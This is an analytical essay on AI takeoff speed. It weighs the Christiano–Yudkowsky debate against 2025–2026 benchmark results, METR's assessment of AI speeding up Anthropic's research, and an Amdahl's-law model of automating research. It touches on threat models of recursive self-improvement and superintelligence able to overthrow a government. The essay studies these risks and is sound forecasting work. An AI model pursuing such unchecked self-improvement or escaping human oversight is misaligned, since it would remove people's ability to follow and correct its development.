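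### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth curves

Christiano thinks AI will develop gradually, as most important technologies have. In the 2021 exchange he listed early computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, cars and solar panels as examples, and said that Yudkowsky was in effect predicting another atomic bomb. He thinks jumps happen mostly in fields where few people work, because many easy improvements remain and one clever team can find several at once. As a technology becomes valuable, more people work on it and progress gets steadier. He expects companies to have spent trillions of dollars on AI by the time it can improve itself, so nobody should be able to make a jump like DeepMind's in Go.

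A week before the conversation about Go, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the human range. Christiano said "we will move slowly through the human range on many tasks". He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and so on. He thought that once AI contributed as much to a field as humans did, its contribution would take about a year to double, rather than weeks.

Yudkowsky replied that one can always find something continuous in the history of an invention. An hour before the Chicago reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining, but its output still didn't rise smoothly. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo contained few new ideas compared with earlier AI, yet in his view it broke the trend in Go. He also asked which cryptocurrency came a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth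 of its transactions.

He also objected that AlphaGo seems normal and predictable only in hindsight. "We can always tell stories like that about the past", he wrote, and he did not remember AI researchers announcing a year beforehand that they were about to beat the professionals. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. People can then plot IQ and see steady growth, but they might not have known beforehand that IQ was the thing to plot.

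A measure chosen after the event is open to objection, so the test is whether anyone used the curve in advance. Brundage reports that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading Go programs, thought it would take another decade. The extrapolation was more accurate than Coulom's intuition, but progress had slowed in the years just before AlphaGo, and an updated forecast might have given a later date.

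Curves are less reliable for forecasting things they don't measure. In 1988 Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the power needed for a humanlike mind before 2010, and a $1,000 computer to have it by 2030. Yudkowsky agrees that Moravec was right about the growth of computing power. But the hardware didn't produce such a mind, because nobody yet had the algorithms. A smooth curve of AI's scores could similarly mislead people about what AI will be able to do in the world.

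None of this shows that the passage will be fast. If smooth curves are weak evidence about the future, they cannot rule out a slow passage any more than a fast one. In the exchange, Cotra recalled that Yudkowsky had allowed for anything from two hours, in the middle of an intelligence explosion, to a couple of years, if progress was more like scaling up AlphaGo. She remarked that a couple of years was basically Christiano's view. Yudkowsky said he could imagine a "very weird 2-year or 3-month period" with half-genius systems around. Christiano ruled out two hours, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he puts the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three. So by 2021 neither of them thought history had ruled out the other's outcome.

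### General-purpose models in 2025 and 2026

The board-game programs each did one thing. Since then, single models have improved at many tasks at once, and their scores have risen much faster. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8%. Twenty-two months later, in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). The newer model used tools, so the comparison isn't exact.

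Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of small interactive puzzles, rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup. If these scores measured a passage through the human range, that passage would have taken about eight months, which is too fast to count as soft.

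But neither test measures the whole human range. No one is an expert in every field Humanity's Last Exam covers, so it's unclear what the best human would score. ARC-AGI-3 was designed around puzzles that people could solve and current models could not, so models' scores start near zero however much progress came before. On its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later. Scores on each test can rise quickly even though the underlying improvement in reasoning has taken years.

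Mathematics has clearer human benchmarks. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems in July 2024, enough for a silver medal. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five, enough for gold. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong contributor djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, compared with an earlier record of four in a whole year.

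In about two and a half years, AI went from winning a silver medal at the mathematics Olympiad for school students to solving famous problems faster than the whole profession had. Olympiad medallists are far better at mathematics than ordinary adults, so crossing the full human range took longer. In chess, the climb from professional level to the top would have taken about sixteen years at the average pace. Progress in mathematics was several times faster, but still slow enough for people to follow from year to year.

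In early 2022 Christiano gave at most an 8% chance that an AI could win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The outcome favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two. However, they were predicting when AI would reach a certain level, and reaching it early doesn't settle how long AI takes to go from ordinary to superhuman ability.

Programming looks more like what Christiano expected. In 2021 he called OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model, a much better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful. Five years later, coding models are widely used but have not reached the top of the human range. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026 on FrontierCode 2.0, where the grade depends on whether a project's maintainer would accept the AI's changes. This was the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

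Whether AI has passed through the human range quickly or slowly depends on whether one counts single abilities or the whole set. Recent models have crossed large parts of the range in some subjects within one to three years, but their abilities are so uneven that crossing the whole range has taken much longer. In November 2026 the same generation of models was helping to settle century-old mathematical problems and, unless someone adapted the setup for them, failing at least a fifth of a set of puzzles that people can solve. In 2021 Yudkowsky considered the possibility that systems less general than humans might "hang around for a few years" first. He said that if GPT-3, a language model from 2020, counted as such a system, "that clock has already started", which would make the period six years long so far.

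A takeoff depends on the abilities needed for AI research, and the last of these to develop may matter most. A model that proves theorems better than anyone but often chooses the wrong experiment still needs people. By the time it learns to choose well, its other abilities will already be far above human level, so it may not spend long as merely the equal of a human researcher. Uneven abilities can therefore make AI slow to approach human level at research but quick to get through the last part of the human range.

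### Human researchers behind the crossings

In nearly all of these cases, people designed the programs, chose the training methods and paid for the hardware, so the crossing times reflect the pace of human research. That pace could change greatly once AI does the work, as Christiano's own forecast shows. In a simple model where AI researchers replace human ones, he expected AI's output to double once a year until the replacement, then in six months, then in three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into a single year.

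AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind revealed in October 2017, is the closest historical example of a closed loop of self-improvement. It learned Go without human games, by playing against itself and training on the results, so each improvement gave it a stronger opponent. It became superhuman after three days, according to MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. Christiano agreed in 2021 that AI would improve AI extremely fast if the process were like this.

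AI research differs from Go in ways that should make the loop slower. A Go program can determine who won a game with very little computation, so it can play millions of games and learn from every one. A researcher who changes a model's design often has to train a new model to find out whether the change helped. AlphaGo Zero also improved only its play. It did not change its learning method, which DeepMind's researchers designed nearly fifty years after the first Go program.

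## The record so far of AI doing AI research

Since 2025, AI systems have started to help design new AI systems, so there are now direct observations of the loop Yudkowsky wrote about in 2008. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### Code written and work led

Building a leading model takes both engineering and research. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, engineering means writing code, setting up the computing systems and overseeing training, while research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

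Claude's share is largest in engineering. Anthropic stated in its public offering filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, as reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The average engineer there contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the same filing.

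These figures are a poor guide to research speed. A program can be longer without doing more, and when code is cheap, people ask for programs they would never have paid anyone to write. In June, Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer compared with 2021–2025. According to the news site tokenfeed, the company thought this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a survey, 130 employees estimated a fourfold gain, but Anthropic believed the true figure was somewhat lower.

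Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the 10% of OpenAI researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures measure an input to research, so we can't tell from them how much research output increased.

Anthropic also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The estimate came from ratings made by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Because AI systems were judging how much AI systems had done and had to decide what counts as leading, the exact level is uncertain, but the rise is too large to dismiss as a rating error.

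In another internal experiment, Anthropic tested research judgement more directly by comparing Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This rise was much smaller than the one in code, though research consists largely of such choices.

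### How much faster AI is improving

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, tried to find out whether this activity was making AI improve faster. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They measured progress with an index that combines each model's scores on many benchmarks.

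Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

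METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. A simple division implies that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also thought that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI may improve fastest.

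Informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only with the scores of unreleased models. This is a problem for the idea that people could follow a soft takeoff and respond to it, because most of them would be looking at released models.

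Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In her model, capability grows through training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to add one doubling a year, for a total of two. If the total is now four and compute still adds one, better methods must add three, so researchers must find them three times as fast.

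Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and compute grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Cotra first puts the required increase in labour at four to nine times, then raises her guess to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve.

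The squaring step assumes that labour can partly replace compute. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, that assumption must be at least partly true, which rules out the most severe version of the compute bottleneck. A milder version could still stop the acceleration later, although METR found no obvious obstacle to a further speed-up over the next year.

### Trials and surveys of individual speed

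People are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. Between February and June 2025, METR (2026) ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, with AI tools allowed on a randomly chosen subset of the tasks. The programmers expected to be faster with AI, but they took about 20% longer. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 40% longer.

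METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but by February 2026 considered its data unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers are probably the ones AI helps most, so without them the measured benefit is too small. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR nevertheless interprets the new data as a sign that more recent models do speed developers up.

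A slowdown in early 2025 is compatible with a large gain in late 2026, since the tools, people and tasks were all different. But the trial is a good reason to distrust the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of how Anthropic's employees used its models and concluded that the results were little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing was a problem, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Cotra's figure of ten gives the staff's figure some support because it comes from a separate calculation, but that calculation rests on several untested assumptions.

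### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR has a longer record of what AI can do on its own. It measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks are in software. From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, as METR (2026) confirmed when it revised the series. The Next Web puts the more recent doubling time at about four months.

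Individual models give a similar impression. Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about twelve hours. That is seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or one about every three months. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 2.3 to 3.6 months.

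The interval is so wide because the test has few tasks hard enough for the newest models. METR has also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still find fast progress in November, but they also find that progress is increasingly hard to measure.

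The doubling time has almost certainly shortened, but this doesn't show that AI was speeding up its own development. The change began around 2024, when Claude led hardly any of Anthropic's research. Human researchers with growing budgets and new training methods must have produced most of the change.

The series also gives a rough duration for part of a takeoff. Going from tasks that take an expert an hour to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires eleven doublings, which would take 3.7 years at four months each or 6.4 years at seven. Both durations are well inside the human-timescale window. The calculation assumes a constant doubling time, which recursive self-improvement would change.

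### What partial automation can do to research speed

Amdahl's law helps to explain why AI can do so much of the work without research becoming many times faster. Suppose that AI takes over a share f of the work and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take a year now takes 1 − f years, so research speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − f).

With 26% of the work automated, research can go at most 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup would be smaller, because AI systems also take time to do their share.

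If Claude's 26% were f, it could not account for the doubling that METR found, let alone Cotra's tenfold rise in labour. But f is the share of time that the automated tasks took before AI did them, whereas Anthropic's figure covers the company's current work. Suppose that people still do 100 hours of work, and Claude adds experiments that would have taken them 35 hours but that they would not otherwise have run. Claude then leads 26% of the total, but the original work goes no faster.

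Work that Claude leads also takes time, because training runs take as long whoever starts them and people have to supervise. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, which the 26% doesn't include. Even if the work Claude leads took no time, people would have to finish the other 74% about 7.4 times as fast for a tenfold speed-up. That may be possible for writing code, but it seems less likely for deciding what the code should test.

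The 90% figure for code can't be used as f, because writing code is only part of research. If coding used to take 40% of researchers' time and AI removed 90% of that, f would be 36% and research would go at most 1.6 times as fast. The 45-fold rise in code is therefore consistent with the twofold rise in progress.

The formula also shows how a speedup can start gradually and end abruptly. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. The timing depends on how quickly AI takes over the last tasks. The table starts from 26% in August 2026 and, for illustration, treats that figure as f. In one case, AI takes over another 25 percentage points every six months, as it did between February and August. In the other, it takes over half of the remaining work every six months.

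| Share automated | Limit on speed | Months from August 2026, adding 25 points every six months | Months from August 2026, halving the remainder every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 10 times | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| 99% | 100 times | 17.5 | 37.3 |

The two cases are hard to tell apart for almost a year and a half, and both reach a speed limit of ten at about the same time. The limit then rises from ten to a hundred in about two months in the first case, but takes twenty months in the second, where it doubles every half-year. We therefore can't tell from data on the early stages of automation how the last stage will go.

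If some of the work can never be automated, the curve flattens instead. With 5% of it left to people, or to experiments that take as long as ever, research can go at most twenty times as fast. The calculation also omits feedback. Faster research produces better AI sooner, and that AI can then take over more of the remaining tasks, so the automated share might rise faster than either column assumes.

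### Whether this is already a soft takeoff

A defender of soft takeoff can point to these two years as the beginning of one. AI entered the research process piece by piece, and people set the pace by building the models and deciding what to hand over. Progress became perhaps twice as fast over about a year, and outsiders could measure the change, though a little late. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that has Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that happened, AI would have gone from leading under 1% of the work to almost all of it in just under two years, which is inside the window.

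In 2008, Yudkowsky expected a self-improving program either to stall, like EURISKO, or to explode. AI research at Anthropic has so far done neither, which counts against his argument. The feedback has been strong enough to measure and has apparently grown for a year, but progress is still slow enough to follow. Yudkowsky thought this middle ground would require a suspiciously exact law of diminishing returns, but it turns out to need only a feedback loop that closes gradually, with people doing whatever AI can't yet do.

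The opposing interpretation is that the loop hasn't closed, so the takeoff in Yudkowsky's sense hasn't started. He wrote in 2008 that people would have to advance a young AI by ordinary research until it could do AI theory itself, and nothing in Anthropic's figures conflicts with that. The early history of the Chicago reactor illustrates the point. While Fermi's team was still building it, each neutron led on average to k new ones, with k below 1. A chain that began with one stray neutron therefore died out after

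1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons in all. This has the same form as the limit on research speed. At k = 0.9 each stray neutron produced a chain of ten, and at k = 0.99 a chain of a hundred. The builders raised k by adding layers of graphite and uranium by hand, so the neutron count rose at the builders' pace. Once k passed 1, the reaction grew without any stray neutrons and at a pace of its own. On this view, human researchers are the stray neutrons, and measurements made while AI still depends on them tell us little about what it will do without them.

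The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI fully improves itself and only compute limits the pace, so human review and decisions no longer slow research. How much faster research would go depends on how much of today's delay comes from people and how much from experiments. Anthropic has not published that breakdown.

Both interpretations fit the figures, but they don't support Yudkowsky's claim equally well. If the decisive part of the takeoff begins only when people stop being a bottleneck, the record doesn't cover it and can't rule out a slow version. If the takeoff includes the period when AI gradually takes over the research, the record contains one example, and it is going slowly. By 2013, Yudkowsky had allowed for months or years in which an AI improves itself without being superintelligent. The slow pace so far therefore counts against his strong 2008 claim much more than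 against his later position.

The record so far also gives some warning that a takeoff could be fast. The duration of a takeoff is inversely proportional to its starting rate, so if AI has already doubled the pace of progress when it takes over the research, the remaining progress will take half as long as it would have starting from the old pace.

### Forecasts in November 2026

Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind during the autumn. By mid-November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thinks automated research would then make so much progress in a single year that AI would match the best human experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027.

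Patel's main reason is mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous problems in about two years. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the famous problems without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training method works. AI can find many such methods through persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields.

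The reply is persuasive about what AI research requires, but less so about speed. Checking a proof takes little compute, like scoring a game of Go, but testing a training method on a large model takes a lot. Patel (2026) also accepts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who estimated the returns to research for chess and computer vision, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts the same chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. They agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different and that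 either one is high enough to require a plan.

Christiano defended gradual progress against Yudkowsky in 2021. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. This forecast is compatible with gradual progress, because superintelligence could arrive soon even if the takeoff is slow. If it arrived in late 2027, that would be nearly two years after a time when AI led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. The takeoff would be soft if measured from that time, but it might have lasted only months or weeks if measured from the day AI no longer needed human researchers.
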